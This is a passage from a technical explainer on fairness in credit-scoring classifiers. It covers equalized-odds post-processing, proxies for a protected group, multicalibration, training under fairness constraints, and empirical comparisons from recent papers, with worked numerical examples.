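Withholding A fails in the ε population if another feature matches A closely enough. Suppose a feature Z matches A for 95% of people and gives no other information about X or Y. Z then matches the outcome for 86% of people, while X matches it for only 80%, so the best classifier without A outputs Z. This classifier approves 95% of both repayers and defaulters in group 1, and 5% of both in group 0. Its output doesn't help predict repayment within either group, so its correction is again a coin flip. The same happens whenever Z matches A for more than 87.5% of people.

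A score computed from X and Z remains much more useful after correction. Its values are 0.961 and 0.606 for people with Z = 1, and 0.394 and 0.039 for people with Z = 0, where the higher value in each pair belongs to X = 1. The lender could recover X exactly by approving scores of 0.961 and 0.394 and refusing the other two, but would find it hard to explain to an applicant why it refuses 0.606 and approves 0.394. If the lender instead uses ordinary cutoffs for each group and decides some cases at random, the error rate is 22.8%.

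The lender could also delete the copies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes proxy removal as a popular approach and notes that policymakers may expect it. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) uses the term suppression for the strict version, which removes every feature that correlates strongly with the group. But useful features correlate with the group too. In the ε population, 74% of the people with X = 1 belong to group 1, although X satisfies equalized odds perfectly. A lender that deleted X along with A would have nothing left to predict from. More generally, *Classification* proves that if groups repay at different rates, any score that satisfies equalized odds and carries information about a yes-or-no outcome must depend on the group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025)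 quotes the scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who warn that withholding such variables often removes criteria that are relevant to the decision for good reasons.

Sharma, whose framework for detecting proxies was described earlier, proposes adjusting proxies instead of deleting them. For example, the length of a credit history reveals an applicant's age. Capping very long histories would hide the oldest applicants and keep some of the information about credit risk. The general method trains a second model to add a correction to each person's value, so that no range of values points too strongly to one group. In Sharma's tests on synthetic and public data, models predicted better with the adjusted features than without those features. Because the method adjusts each proxy separately, several weak proxies can still reveal the group when combined.

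Hiding A doesn't stop a good model from using it either. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) builds on Divol and Gaucher's result that, when A is hidden, the best numerical prediction satisfying a fairness condition implicitly infers A from the other features. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) treats a model given A as a special case of one that isn't, with the inferred probability of group membership fixed at 0 or 1. Withholding A replaces its known value with an estimate, which makes the predictions worse if the estimate is poor.

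Leaving A out of the score can reduce accuracy even under equalized odds, because the optimal score may need A to interpret X. One of Tang and Zhang's populations, described earlier, is an extreme case. In group 0, X = 1 for 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, but in group 1 it is 20% and 70%. Suppose that the groups are the same size and that half of each repays. Without A, the two patterns cancel out, so every applicant has a score of 50% and no correction can do better than a coin flip. With A, each applicant has a score of 73% or 22%. This score satisfies equalized odds without correction, and approving the applicants with the higher score gives an error rate of 25%. *Classification* gives a realistic example from medicine, where the right medication sometimes depends on race because race correlates with underlying causes.

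The lender therefore gets the best accuracy by including A as a model input, keeping the score, and correcting it afterwards. But the legal objection to using A in individual decisions may rule out both that input and the separate cutoffs, in which case a model without A may be the only one the lender can use.

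## Linear models that may use only a few features

Keeping the score does not help if the model has already discarded X. The guarantee for the Bayes optimal score assumes an unrestricted model, but lenders usually restrict theirs, because a model with too much freedom fits the noise in a finite sample. Woodworth and colleagues show in their second example that an ordinary restriction of this kind can ruin the correction, even when the lender minimizes squared error and never rounds the score to yes or no.

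This example again uses the population in which A matches the outcome Y for 90% of people and X matches it for 80%. The model is now linear, h = w₁X + w₂A + b, and its loss is the average of (Y − h)². The best trivial predictor is the constant 0.5, which has a loss of 0.25.

Requiring the model to be linear does not raise the minimum loss in this population. With no limit on the weights, the best linear model is 0.281X + 0.665A + 0.027, with a loss of 0.075. Its four values are the Bayes optimal scores, so a correction can recover X from them.

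### One feature only

Now suppose the model may use only one feature. The best model built on A is 0.8A + 0.1. It predicts 0.9 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 0, which are the groups' repayment rates, and its loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The best model built on X is 0.6X + 0.2, with a loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so a lender that cares only about accuracy picks A.

The output is a score, but it takes only one value per group, so the correction makes it useless, just as it did the classifier that equals A. The best corrected predictor is the constant 0.5, which raises the loss from 0.09 to 0.25. The model built on X already satisfies equalized odds. Its squared loss is 0.16, the lowest possible under equalized odds, even for predictors that use both features.

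Before the correction, adding X to a model that already has A lowers the loss only from 0.09 to 0.075, so a procedure that selects features by accuracy could easily drop X as nearly redundant. But X is the only useful information left after the correction.

### A cap on the weights

Woodworth and colleagues also study a softer limit, which caps the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂|, as does the lasso, a standard method for fitting linear models with few features. Their cap is 1/2 − 2ε, or 0.3 for ε = 0.1. The model may use both features, but the best model under this cap is 0.3A + 0.35, which gives X no weight.

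To see why, consider how fast the loss falls as each weight rises, with b always set to its best value:

for A: 0.4 − 0.5w₂ − 0.24w₁

for X: 0.3 − 0.5w₁ − 0.24w₂

The first number in each line reflects how closely the feature tracks the outcome. The second term is the diminishing return on that feature's own weight, and the third accounts for the information X and A share. When both weights are zero, adding weight to A reduces the loss faster than adding it to X, at a rate of 0.4 against 0.3. When A has the whole 0.3 of weight, the rates are 0.25 for A and 0.228 for X, so moving a little weight to X would increase the loss. Because the loss is convex, no other split does better.

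| Model | Limit | Loss | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.281X + 0.665A + 0.027 | None | 0.075 | 0.16 |
| 0.8A + 0.1 | One feature | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 0.6X + 0.2 | One feature | 0.16 | Needs none |
| 0.3A + 0.35 | Cap of 0.3 | 0.1525 | 0.25 |
| 0.3X + 0.35 | Cap of 0.3 | 0.1825 | Needs none |

Woodworth and colleagues give the last model's loss as 1/16 + 3ε/2 + 3ε², but the final sign should be a minus. At ε = 0.1, this changes the value from 0.2425 to 0.1825. Their claim is still true because they state only that the loss is "at most" this much. But the printed expression exceeds 0.25 once ε is above about 0.104, and is then too large to show that the fair model beats a constant. The correct expression stays below 0.25 for every ε under 1/4.

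A small change in the cap can prevent the collapse. The two rates become equal when A's weight reaches 5/13, or about 0.385, and any further weight is split equally between A and X. With a cap of 0.38, the corrected loss is therefore 0.25. With a cap of 0.39, X gets a weight of about 0.003, the score takes four values, and a correction computed from the exact population distribution can recover X and reach a loss of 0.16. In practice, sampling error or rounding could easily erase a difference of 0.003.

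The type of limit matters too. Ridge regression penalizes the sum of squared weights, which favors spreading weight over related features. In this population it gives X a positive weight no matter how strong the penalty is, so in principle the correction can always recover X.

### Being right on average within many subsets

In *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022) propose multicalibration as a property of the score that is weaker than Bayes optimality but still enough for a good correction. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*.

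Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated not just in the population as a whole but within every subset in some large collection, and the subsets may overlap. Formally, a score f that takes finitely many values is α-approximately multicalibrated if, for every subset S in the collection,

Σ_v P(f = v, S) · |v − P(Y = 1 | f = v, S)| ≤ α.

For each value of the score, the formula compares that value with the share of people who repay among those in S who receive it, then weights the difference by the number of people in that group.

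The model 0.8A + 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, even within each group, because 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 repay. But it predicts 0.9 for everyone with A = 1, and only 69.2% of those with X = 0 repay. These people are 13% of the population, so they contribute 0.13 × (0.9 − 0.692) = 0.027 to the error. For group 0, the model predicts 0.1 for people with X = 0, of whom only 2.7% repay, which adds another 0.027. The total error on the subset X = 0 is therefore 0.054, which a separate calibration check for each group would miss.

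### What multicalibration guarantees

The theorem of Globus-Harris and colleagues compares the corrected model with the best fair rule in a class H that the lender chooses in advance, such as all small decision trees. The score must be multicalibrated on the groups, on the subsets that the rules in H approve, and on the intersections of the two. If the groups overlap, it must also be calibrated on the subsets that the correction's own cutoffs create. Then

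error of the corrected model ≤ error of the best fair rule in H + 5α + 4√α.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for the Bayes optimal score, where the corrected model matches every fair predictor of any kind. If no rule in H uses a particular informative feature, the score may ignore that feature too, and the theorem does not limit the lender's resulting loss.

Suppose H contains the rule "approve if X = 1" in the ε = 0.1 population. That rule is fair and has an error rate of 20%, so correcting a multicalibrated score gives an error rate of at most 20% plus the slack. The slack is about 4 percentage points with α = 0.0001 and 45 with α = 0.01. For the score 0.8A + 0.1, α is at least 0.054 and the slack exceeds 100 points, which is consistent with the collapse.

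Globus-Harris and colleagues state the theorem for false positive rates. They weight each group's gap by the share of the whole population made up of that group's defaulters. The guarantee is therefore weak for small groups, which is why Woodworth and colleagues reject this kind of relaxation.

The printed theorem also bounds the corrected model's gap by the gap of the best fair rule in H, plus a multiple of α. This cannot hold in general, because if H contains only a constant, the best fair rule has zero gap, while the correction allows a gap up to the chosen tolerance whenever that improves accuracy. The paper's other results support a bound of the chosen tolerance plus roughly √α.

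The method has two practical advantages over setting cutoffs separately. Once the lender has the score, the correction needs data on applicants but not their outcomes. The method also needs only one adjustable number per group, even when groups overlap, as those defined by race and by sex do. With separate cutoffs, ten overlapping groups could require up to 1,024 cutoffs, one for each intersection.

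Appendices extend the theorem to false negative rates, overall error rates and demographic parity, but one at a time, whereas equalized odds constrains false positives and false negatives together. Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022), in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, cover equalized odds explicitly. For common losses such as squared error, they require only two things of the score:

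1. Within each group, it is calibrated.
2. Within each group, its errors are uncorrelated with every rule in the comparison class, a condition called group multiaccuracy.

The model 0.8A + 0.1 passes the first test but fails the second because it underestimates repayment in both groups when X = 1. If a score passes both, the lender can treat it as the true probability of repayment and solve for the best fair rule, which is a derived predictor.

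The slack in Hu and colleagues' theorem is proportional to the error in the two conditions, so for small errors it is much smaller than slack proportional to the square root of the error. But the theorem requires groups that don't overlap, so a lender with overlapping groups has to split them into all their intersections first.

### Repairing the one-feature model

Globus-Harris and colleagues give an algorithm, adapted from earlier work, that turns any model into a multicalibrated one. It finds a score value and a subset where the prediction is wrong on average, replaces the prediction there with the observed repayment rate, and repeats. Starting from 0.8A + 0.1, with the subsets X = 0 and X = 1 and ignoring rounding, it proceeds like this:

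| Step | People whose score changes | Old score | New score | Loss | Loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.090 | 0.25 |
| 1 | A = 1, X = 0 | 0.9 | 0.692 | 0.084 | 0.25 |
| 2 | A = 0, X = 1 | 0.1 | 0.308 | 0.079 | 0.16 |
| 3 | A = 1, X = 1 | 0.9 | 0.973 | 0.077 | 0.16 |
| 4 | A = 0, X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.075 | 0.16 |

After the first step, the score is informative in group 1 but still constant in group 0, and one uninformative group is enough to make the correction trivial. After the second step, the correction can recover X, although the score is not yet multicalibrated. The last two steps make the score more accurate but do not improve the corrected predictor's accuracy. Multicalibration is therefore sufficient for a good correction but not necessary, at least when the lender has outcome data to set the cutoffs.

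The repaired model uses both features, so it breaks the one-feature limit that caused the problem. No one-feature model could be multicalibrated here. A model that uses only A is wrong about people with X = 0, and a model that uses only X is wrong about the groups. The model 0.6X + 0.2 predicts 0.8 for everyone with X = 1, but among these people, 97% of group 1 and 31% of group 0 repay. A lender limited to one feature would have to choose X for the sake of fairness, which means considering fairness during training.

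Globus-Harris and colleagues conclude, however, that a lender without such a limit should train a score that is accurate within groups, even if it eventually wants equal error rates, rather than train for equal error rates directly. The lender can then tighten, loosen or replace the fairness condition without retraining, whereas a model trained for one condition may have lost the information needed to meet another.

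### The cost in data and computation

Multicalibration is easy with a few fixed subsets. The lender can divide people into cells by which subsets they belong to and predict the average outcome in each cell. The example has four cells, and their averages give the Bayes optimal score. The amount of data needed grows as 1/α², as it does for estimating an average.

Large collections of subsets require more data. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, Collina and colleagues (2026) prove that about 1/α³ examples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of subsets may grow as the error α shrinks. Halving the error then takes about eight times as much data. By their conversion, the original 2017 algorithm needed about 1/α⁷ examples, so halving the error took 128 times as much.

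Computation is the harder problem, since Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that achieving multicalibration is as hard as weak agnostic learning. In that task, whenever some rule in a class predicts the outcome clearly better than chance, the learner must find a rule in the class that does at least slightly better than chance. Hu and colleagues' weaker conditions may be easier to meet. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) finds that adding calibration over the whole population to multiaccuracy takes little more computation than multiaccuracy alone, but Hu and colleagues' conditions require both calibration and multiaccuracy within each group.

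Collina and colleagues' algorithm has to go through every subset in the collection, which is impossible for a class such as all small decision trees. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) avoids this by repeatedly calling an ordinary learning routine that finds the best-fitting rule in the class. The method needs about d/α³ examples and d/α⁶ calls, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. Earlier methods of this kind needed 1/α⁷ examples or more. The number of calls is polynomial but still enormous. For d = 10 and α = 0.01, it is about 10¹³, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

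These bounds describe the worst case, and ordinary models may do well even without a guarantee. Globus-Harris and colleagues corrected gradient-boosted trees on census data from Pennsylvania without making them multicalibrated first. With a tolerance of 0.01, the largest weighted gap was 0.0098 and the error rate was 19.9%.

Other recent work makes multicalibrated scores easier to use. Collina and colleagues' algorithm produces a randomized score, so the same applicant could get different scores on different days. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) removes the randomness from the score without needing more data, though the correction procedure may still use randomness. Outcome data can also be scarce. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports that incomplete or indirect labels can improve the multicalibration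 of models trained on ordinary labels, in tests that included credit and mortgage data.

For settings without fairness constraints, *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a predictor can compete with every rule in a class, for every loss in a large family, and still not be multicalibrated. The paper constructs one whose average prediction differs from the true average by at least 25 percentage points, so it isn't even calibrated overall. It also considers a stronger guarantee, that the predictor's own probabilities can be used to forecast correctly how it will compare with the other rules, and shows that this does require a form of calibration and multiaccuracy.

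A lender that buys its score from a vendor may be unable to check whether the score is multicalibrated. Okoroafor proves that, for some classes, approximating a given predictor's multicalibration error is NP-hard, although learning a new multicalibrated predictor for the same class is feasible. The lender can efficiently estimate a stricter measure, swap multicalibration error, which lets the subset being checked vary with the predicted value. A low result would show that the score is multicalibrated, but a high one would be inconclusive.

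## Imposing the constraint in training before correcting

A lender that can retrain its model can impose the fairness condition during training. Woodworth and colleagues conclude from their counterexamples that, in general, this is necessary for predictions to be both accurate and fair. In their two-step procedure, the lender first trains the model under an approximate version of equalized odds, then corrects the disparity that remains.

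### The two steps

The lender chooses a class of models, such as all small decision trees, and splits its past borrowers at random into two halves.

1. On the first half, it picks the yes-or-no rule that makes the fewest mistakes, considering only rules whose true positive rates and false positive rates each differ between the groups by less than a chosen tolerance.
2. On the second half, it corrects this rule with the four probabilities k₀, u₀, k₁ and u₁, again minimizing mistakes and again with a tolerance for the gaps.

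Training needs a tolerance because a rule without coin flips can rarely match the rates in a sample exactly. If the sample contains two repayers from one group and three from the other, such a rule can approve none, half or all of the repayers in the first group, and none, a third, two thirds or all of those in the second, so the rates match only if it approves all five or none.

Take the population with ε = 0.1 again, and let the class contain all 16 yes-or-no rules that use X and A. These five matter most:

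| Rule | Error rate | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Predict A | 10% | 100 points |
| Approve if A = 1 and X = 1 | 15% | 80 points |
| Approve if A = 1 or X = 1 | 15% | 80 points |
| Predict X | 20% | 0 |
| Approve everybody | 50% | 0 |

Only four of the 16 rules have a gap below 60 points: predicting X, predicting its opposite, approving everybody and refusing everybody. Predicting X has by far the lowest error of the four, so the training step selects it unless sampling noise prevents it.

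With 2,000 borrowers, each half contains only about 50 repayers from group 0 and 50 defaulters from group 1. The true gaps for X are zero, but with so few people the measured gaps have a standard error of about 6 points. A tolerance of 5 points would therefore exclude X about two times in three and leave the lender with a constant predictor. A tolerance of 20 points would almost never exclude X but would still exclude A.

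The correction then changes very little. Suppose that in the second half X approves 76% of repayers in group 0 and 80% in group 1. If the lender's tolerance is more than 4 points, it changes nothing. If it required equal rates in the sample, it would refuse some of group 1's repayers at random and create a real gap of 4 points where none existed. Either way the error rate stays close to 20%, whereas correcting the classifier that equals A gives an error rate of 50%.

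### A small gap is cheap to correct

If a rule's true positive rates differ between the groups by at most r, and so do its false positive rates, then the best correction satisfies equalized odds exactly and raises the error rate by at most r (Lemma 4 in Woodworth and colleagues' paper).

To prove it, let f be the higher of the two false positive rates and t the lower of the two true positive rates.

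- If t is at least f, both groups can reach the point (f, t), because each group's own point is at least as high and at least as far to the left. Moving there raises no group's false positive rate by more than r and lowers no group's true positive rate by more than r. The error rate therefore rises by at most r.
- If t is below f, the lender can approve everybody with a probability between t and f. This rule has a lower false positive rate than f and a higher true positive rate than t, so it makes fewer mistakes than the point (f, t) would.

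The published proof assumes that all true positive rates are at least 50% and all false positive rates at most 50%, but the lemma holds without that assumption.

For example, suppose a model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group 0, and 77% and 22% in group 1. The largest gap between the groups is 3 points, so correction can raise the error rate by at most 3 points. If the groups are the same size and half of each repays, moving group 0 to group 1's rates raises the error rate from 21.25% to 22.5%. The classifier that equals A has a gap of 100 points, so the lemma gives no useful bound for it.

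### Why training alone leaves a gap

The correction can still be needed when training already limits the gap, because training limits it only in the sample. A large class of models is more likely to contain one that has a small gap in the sample only by chance.

Theorem 2 makes this precise with a constructed population. One candidate rule satisfies equalized odds exactly but makes some mistakes in every group. Every other candidate makes mistakes only on one rare combination of group and outcome, for example repayers in group 1, and does so at a fixed rate, independently of the other candidates.

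Suppose that rate is 10%, the rare combination makes up 5% of the population, and the lender trains on 1,000 people drawn at random. A given unfair candidate has only a 0.7% chance of getting all 1,000 people right, but among 1,000 such candidates, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%. That candidate has no mistakes and no gap in the sample, so the training step will choose it however strict the tolerance is, even though its true gap is 10 points.

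In general, with at least 50% probability, training on n people leaves a gap of at least

(3/4) · ln((|H| − 1)/5) / (n·p),

where |H| is the number of candidates and p is the share of the population in the rarest combination. With the numbers above, this is about 8 points. Woodworth and colleagues take the result as a sign that their upper bound on the gap after training depends on the right quantities. It does confirm that the gap can grow with the size of the class. But the lower bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the upper bound only in proportion to 1/√n, so the true rate could lie anywhere between them.

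Testing the lucky candidate on fresh data will very likely reveal its errors. Among 50 new repayers from group 1, it will get about five wrong, and the chance that it again makes no mistakes is about 0.5%. The correction is also much less likely to look good by luck, because it chooses only four numbers, however many models the lender considered in training. The lender can repeat the correction whenever new outcomes arrive, without retraining the model.

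### How much data the procedure needs

Let d be the VC dimension of the class, the measure of richness introduced earlier. By Theorem 1, the procedure comes within e of the error rate of the best exactly fair rule in the class, with gaps of at most r, if the number of borrowers is about

(d/e² + 1/r²) / p,

up to constant factors and a term for the desired confidence. For d = 10, e = r = 0.05 and p = 5%, as in the running example, this is 88,000 borrowers, of which 80,000 come from the requirement on accuracy and 8,000 from the requirement on the gap. If the rarest combination makes up 0.5% of borrowers, the total is 880,000.

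The gap depends mainly on the rarest combination of group and outcome, because the lender estimates each rate from people in one group with one outcome. If only 200 of a lender's 100,000 past borrowers are repayers from a small group, it can estimate a true positive rate of 80% in that group only to within about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. More data about everyone else does not narrow this margin. The rarest combination also affects accuracy, because the correction turns any gap left after training into additional mistakes. Woodworth and colleagues see this as a further incentive to collect data on minorities.

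The requirement on the gap does not involve d. It matches, up to constants, the data needed just to test one fixed rule for discrimination. The test flags a rule if its sample gap exceeds r/2. With p = 5%, the explicit bound requires about 830,000 people to distinguish a perfectly fair rule from one with a gap of 5 points at 95% confidence. This is very cautious, since a normal approximation suggests that about 30,000 are enough for the rule that predicts X.

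The procedure is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best exactly fair rule in the class. Tang and Zhang object that a class of deterministic rules will generally not contain a useful one, in which case the procedure is guaranteed only to do about as well as a constant rule. Lemma 4 weakens this objection. If the class contains an accurate rule with a gap of 3 points, the lender can set its training tolerance wide enough to admit that rule, and the correction will then reduce accuracy by little more than 3 points.

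### The training step can be intractable

The larger obstacle is that, for almost any interesting class, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is computationally intractable even without a fairness condition. Practitioners usually fit a linear score with a convex loss instead, such as hinge loss. But equalized odds for a score requires the groups' rates to match at every cutoff, and in most populations, only a constant linear score meets this requirement.

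Woodworth and colleagues therefore consider a weaker requirement, in which only the decision, given by the sign of the score, has to be fair. Theorem 3 concerns a learner that must come within 1/8 of the hinge loss of the best linear score with fair decisions, while keeping the gaps in its own decisions below 1/8. If refuting random K-XOR formulas is hard, no efficient algorithm can do this for every population, even if it may output any kind of predictor, including a randomized one. A random K-XOR formula is a long random list of parity constraints, each on K yes-or-no variables. Refuting it means certifying that no assignment of the variables comes close to satisfying all of them. Woodworth and colleagues state that the learning task takes exponential time, but they prove only that the time grows faster than any polynomial in the number of features.

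The proof starts from a learning problem that is known to be hard under the same assumption. Some linear rule predicts the outcome with an error rate below 10%, but no efficient algorithm can reliably find a rule that is clearly better than a coin flip. Woodworth and colleagues build a population around this problem:

- Group 1, with 1/16 of the people, consists of the hard data.
- Group 0, with the other 15/16, has only two kinds of file. Approving one kind and refusing the other gives exactly the true and false positive rates that the unknown linear rule has in group 1.

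Without a fairness condition, a learner could predict well in group 0 and ignore group 1 with little increase in its overall error. Equalized odds requires nearly the same true and false positive rates in both groups, so the learner must also predict well in group 1. An efficient algorithm for fair learning would therefore reach an error rate of at most about 46% on the hard data, which the assumption rules out.

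This is a worst-case result about an artificial population. Learning linear rules from noisy outcomes is hard in the same sense even without the fairness constraint, yet lenders fit logistic regressions every day. In the running example, a computer can try all 16 rules. But the theorem means that a lender with many features has to use a training method that may miss the best fair model.

### A condition on covariances only

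Woodworth and colleagues' way out is to replace equalized odds with a condition they call equalized correlations. A score R satisfies it if

Cov(R, A) · Var(Y) = Cov(R, Y) · Cov(Y, A).

The constraint allows the score and the group to vary together only as much as their separate linear relationships with the outcome imply. For a linear score, this is a single linear equation in the weights, so standard software can minimize a convex loss subject to it. If X, A and Y are jointly Gaussian, a linear score satisfies the constraint exactly when it satisfies equalized odds, and the predictor with the lowest squared error under equalized odds is linear.

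With this condition, correcting afterwards costs nothing. Theorem 5 covers squared error and needs no Gaussian assumption. Let R̂ be the best linear score without any fairness condition, and measure all variables from their averages. The best linear score that satisfies equalized correlations is then

R\* = R̂ − c · (A − R̂ · Cov(Y, A)/Var(Y)),

where the constant c depends only on the variances and covariances of R̂, A and Y. The lender doesn't need X.

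With ε = 0.1, the best linear score was 0.281X + 0.665A + 0.027, and c is 1.422. Back in the original units, the formula gives

R\* = 2.138·R̂ − 1.422·A + 0.142 = 0.6X + 0.2.

This is the model built on X alone, which fully satisfies equalized odds. The result depends on starting from the best linear score with no limit on its weights. If the lender starts from the one-feature model 0.8A + 0.1, every score it can derive is a function of A, and only a constant score satisfies equalized odds.

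Equalized correlations is much weaker than equalized odds. For a yes-or-no outcome such as loan repayment, it limits only a weighted sum of two gaps in approval rates between the groups, one among repayers and one among defaulters, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose the groups are the same size and half of each repays. A lender approves 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in group 1, but 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in group 0. The gap is 30 points in favor of group 1 among repayers and 30 points in favor of group 0 among defaulters, so the condition holds exactly, even though the lender refuses repayers in group 0 four times as often as repayers in group 1.

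Woodworth and colleagues mention an intermediate condition that requires zero covariance between score and group separately for each outcome. This would prevent such cancellation, but it would still compare only average scores. Suppose every repayer in group 1 scores 0.6, while half of the repayers in group 0 score 0.2 and half score 1. Repayers in both groups average 0.6, but a cutoff of 0.5 approves all of them in group 1 and half of them in group 0.

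Tang and Zhang's Theorem 1 identifies a broad family of cases where a linear score cannot satisfy equalized odds. The outcome Y is now a number. X depends linearly on A plus noise, and Y depends linearly on X and on an unmeasured factor that may also depend on A, plus noise. Under mild conditions, if the noise in X and the combined noise in Y are not both Gaussian, every linear score that uses X still depends on A once Y is known. If both are Gaussian, exactly one ratio of the weights on A and X satisfies equalized odds. When Tang and Zhang fitted linear models under equalized correlations to simulated data with Laplace and uniform noise, the predictions still clearly depended on A among people with nearly the same outcome.

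### Training can match any correction of a classifier

Tang and Zhang (Theorem 7) compare the pairs of false and true positive rates that each approach can reach under equalized odds, assuming unlimited data and computation. A predictor trained under the constraint can reach every pair that a correction of the best classifier can, so constrained training does at least as well for any given loss.

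The proof sorts people by group and by the classifier's answer. Among those in group a who received a "yes", a trained predictor can approve different shares of repayers and defaulters because it can use X. A correction cannot distinguish between these people, so it must approve equal shares of both. The same holds for those who received a "no". Tang and Zhang show that the pairs a correction can achieve are exactly those a trained predictor could achieve if it also had to satisfy these equalities.

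In the running example, predicting X approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in group 1. The classifier approves everyone in group 1, so no correction of it can reproduce those rates.

The same kind of equality applies to correcting the Bayes optimal score, but it does no harm there because X adds no information about who will repay once the score and the group are known. The theorem is therefore consistent with the optimality result for that score, and Tang and Zhang call the two results complementary.

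The theorem also assumes that training can choose any randomized function of X and A. If training is restricted to a smaller class, correcting afterward can give a lower error rate, because the corrected model need not belong to that class. In the coin-flip example, correction gave an error rate of 31.8%. If the class contains only the uncorrected model and the two constant predictors, training under exact equalized odds has to choose a constant, which has an error rate of 50%.

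Tang and Zhang used real data to compare the 2016 correction with four methods that impose the constraint during training, all based on logistic regression. The correction came closest to equalized odds but did not have the lowest error.

### Learning features for later correction

Training under a constraint fixes the balance between fairness and accuracy in advance, so a lender that later faces a stricter rule has to retrain. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) propose training the model so that later corrections work well at any level of strictness. They measure fairness by demographic parity, which here means equal approval rates across groups.

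The analysis starts from a formula for the accuracy gained when the lender relaxes exact parity. Suppose exact parity requires a cutoff of 0.7 in one group, but a cutoff of 0.5 would maximize accuracy. The lender then refuses people with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, although most of them would repay. Lowering the cutoff to 0.65 lets it approve an applicant with a score of 0.69, which adds 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 correct decisions on average. Approving an applicant with a score of 0.51 adds only 0.02, and the lender can do so only after relaxing parity almost completely. Relaxing parity slightly therefore raises accuracy most if the scores between 0.5 and 0.7 lie close to 0.7.

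Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB) trains two connected parts for each group: one transforms the applicant's features, and the other computes a score from the result. Training the scoring part minimizes only prediction error. Training the transformation also penalizes the distance between scores in the critical range and the cutoff for exact parity. After training, the lender finds the cutoffs for any tolerance with a quick search. Because each group has its own model, the models cannot rely on A at the expense of X, as the linear models with few features did.

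The formula alone does not establish that this improves the trade-off. Moving people from 0.51 to 0.69 also makes exact parity more expensive, since the lender then refuses better applicants. The case for the method therefore rests on experiments with four data sets:

- CelebA has 202,599 photos of faces, and the task is to predict whether people labeled a face attractive.
- UTKFace has more than 20,000 photos, and the task is to predict whether the person is at least 30.
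- Adult contains census records, and the task is to predict an income above $50,000.
- COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict reoffending within two years.

The protected attribute was race for COMPAS and gender for the others. Sakata and Fukuchi ran each method at ten settings and measured the area that its accuracy and fairness results covered, where more is better. The averages over five runs were:

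| | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFB | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.801 | 0.816 |
| FairBayes (ordinary training, then correction) | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.785 | 0.760 |
| YOTO (one network that takes the setting as an input) | 0.607 | 0.748 | 0.649 | 0.644 |
| EPO (retrained for each setting) | 0.773 | 0.846 | 0.724 | 0.819 |
| FairBiNN (retrained for each setting) | 0.692 | 0.888 | 0.755 | 0.841 |

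GFB had a higher average than ordinary correction on all four data sets. The advantage was clear on CelebA but doubtful on COMPAS, where the median difference between paired runs was only 0.002. FairBiNN did better on UTKFace and COMPAS, though at some settings it produced poor results that GFB avoided.

The time saving is clearer. On CelebA, GFB took about 50 minutes to train and FairBayes took 30, while computing new cutoffs took about 0.05 seconds. FairBiNN took 37 minutes for each setting, or more than six hours for all ten.

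Sakata and Fukuchi's analysis also covers equal opportunity, but they do not test it in their experiments. Their method handles only two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and it uses a single number to set the cutoffs in both groups. They leave equalized odds, which constrains two rates at once, to future work.

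## Tests on census and health survey data

Woodworth and colleagues used populations designed for the purpose to prove that correcting a model after training can make it useless. Cruz and Hardt looked for the same failure in real data in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They trained 11,000 models on US census and health survey records and did not find it. In every setting, they took the most accurate model, gave each group its own cutoffs, and obtained predictors that matched or beat every other model at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. Moritz Hardt also co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced the correction.

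### Comparing like with like

By 2023, hundreds of papers claimed to improve on the 2016 correction. Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors had distorted the comparisons.

One error was comparing methods at different levels of disparity. Developers usually apply the correction so that error rates are exactly equal. Most rival methods leave a gap, and a larger gap allows higher accuracy. If a corrected model is 78% accurate with no gap and a rival is 80% accurate with a gap of 6 points, nobody can tell from these figures which method is better.

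The other error was to compare methods built on different base models. If the correction starts from a logistic regression and the other method uses boosted trees, the other method may perform better only because boosted trees predict better.

Unprocessing accounts for the difference in base models. It takes a model trained under a fairness constraint, keeps its scores, and replaces the constraint with whichever cutoff for each group gives the fewest errors. Suppose a credit model trained for fairness is 80% accurate with a gap of 6 points, and unprocessing makes it 82% accurate with a gap of 25 points. An ordinary model that is 83% accurate has better scores to start from. If correcting the ordinary model to a gap of 6 points leaves it more than 80% accurate, training under the constraint gained nothing.

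Unprocessing barely changes an ordinary model. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are calibrated within every group, and Cruz and Hardt prove that with such scores, the same cutoff minimizes expected loss in every group.

### A linear program for any gap

To compare methods at the same disparity, Cruz and Hardt needed the best correction for any permitted gap r, which popular software packages did not offer. Under exact equalized odds, all groups share one point, so the search is over two numbers. Under relaxed equalized odds, each group a has its own false positive rate f_a and true positive rate t_a. The problem is then to

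minimize P(Y = 0)·f + P(Y = 1)·(1 − t)

subject to, for every pair of groups a and b,

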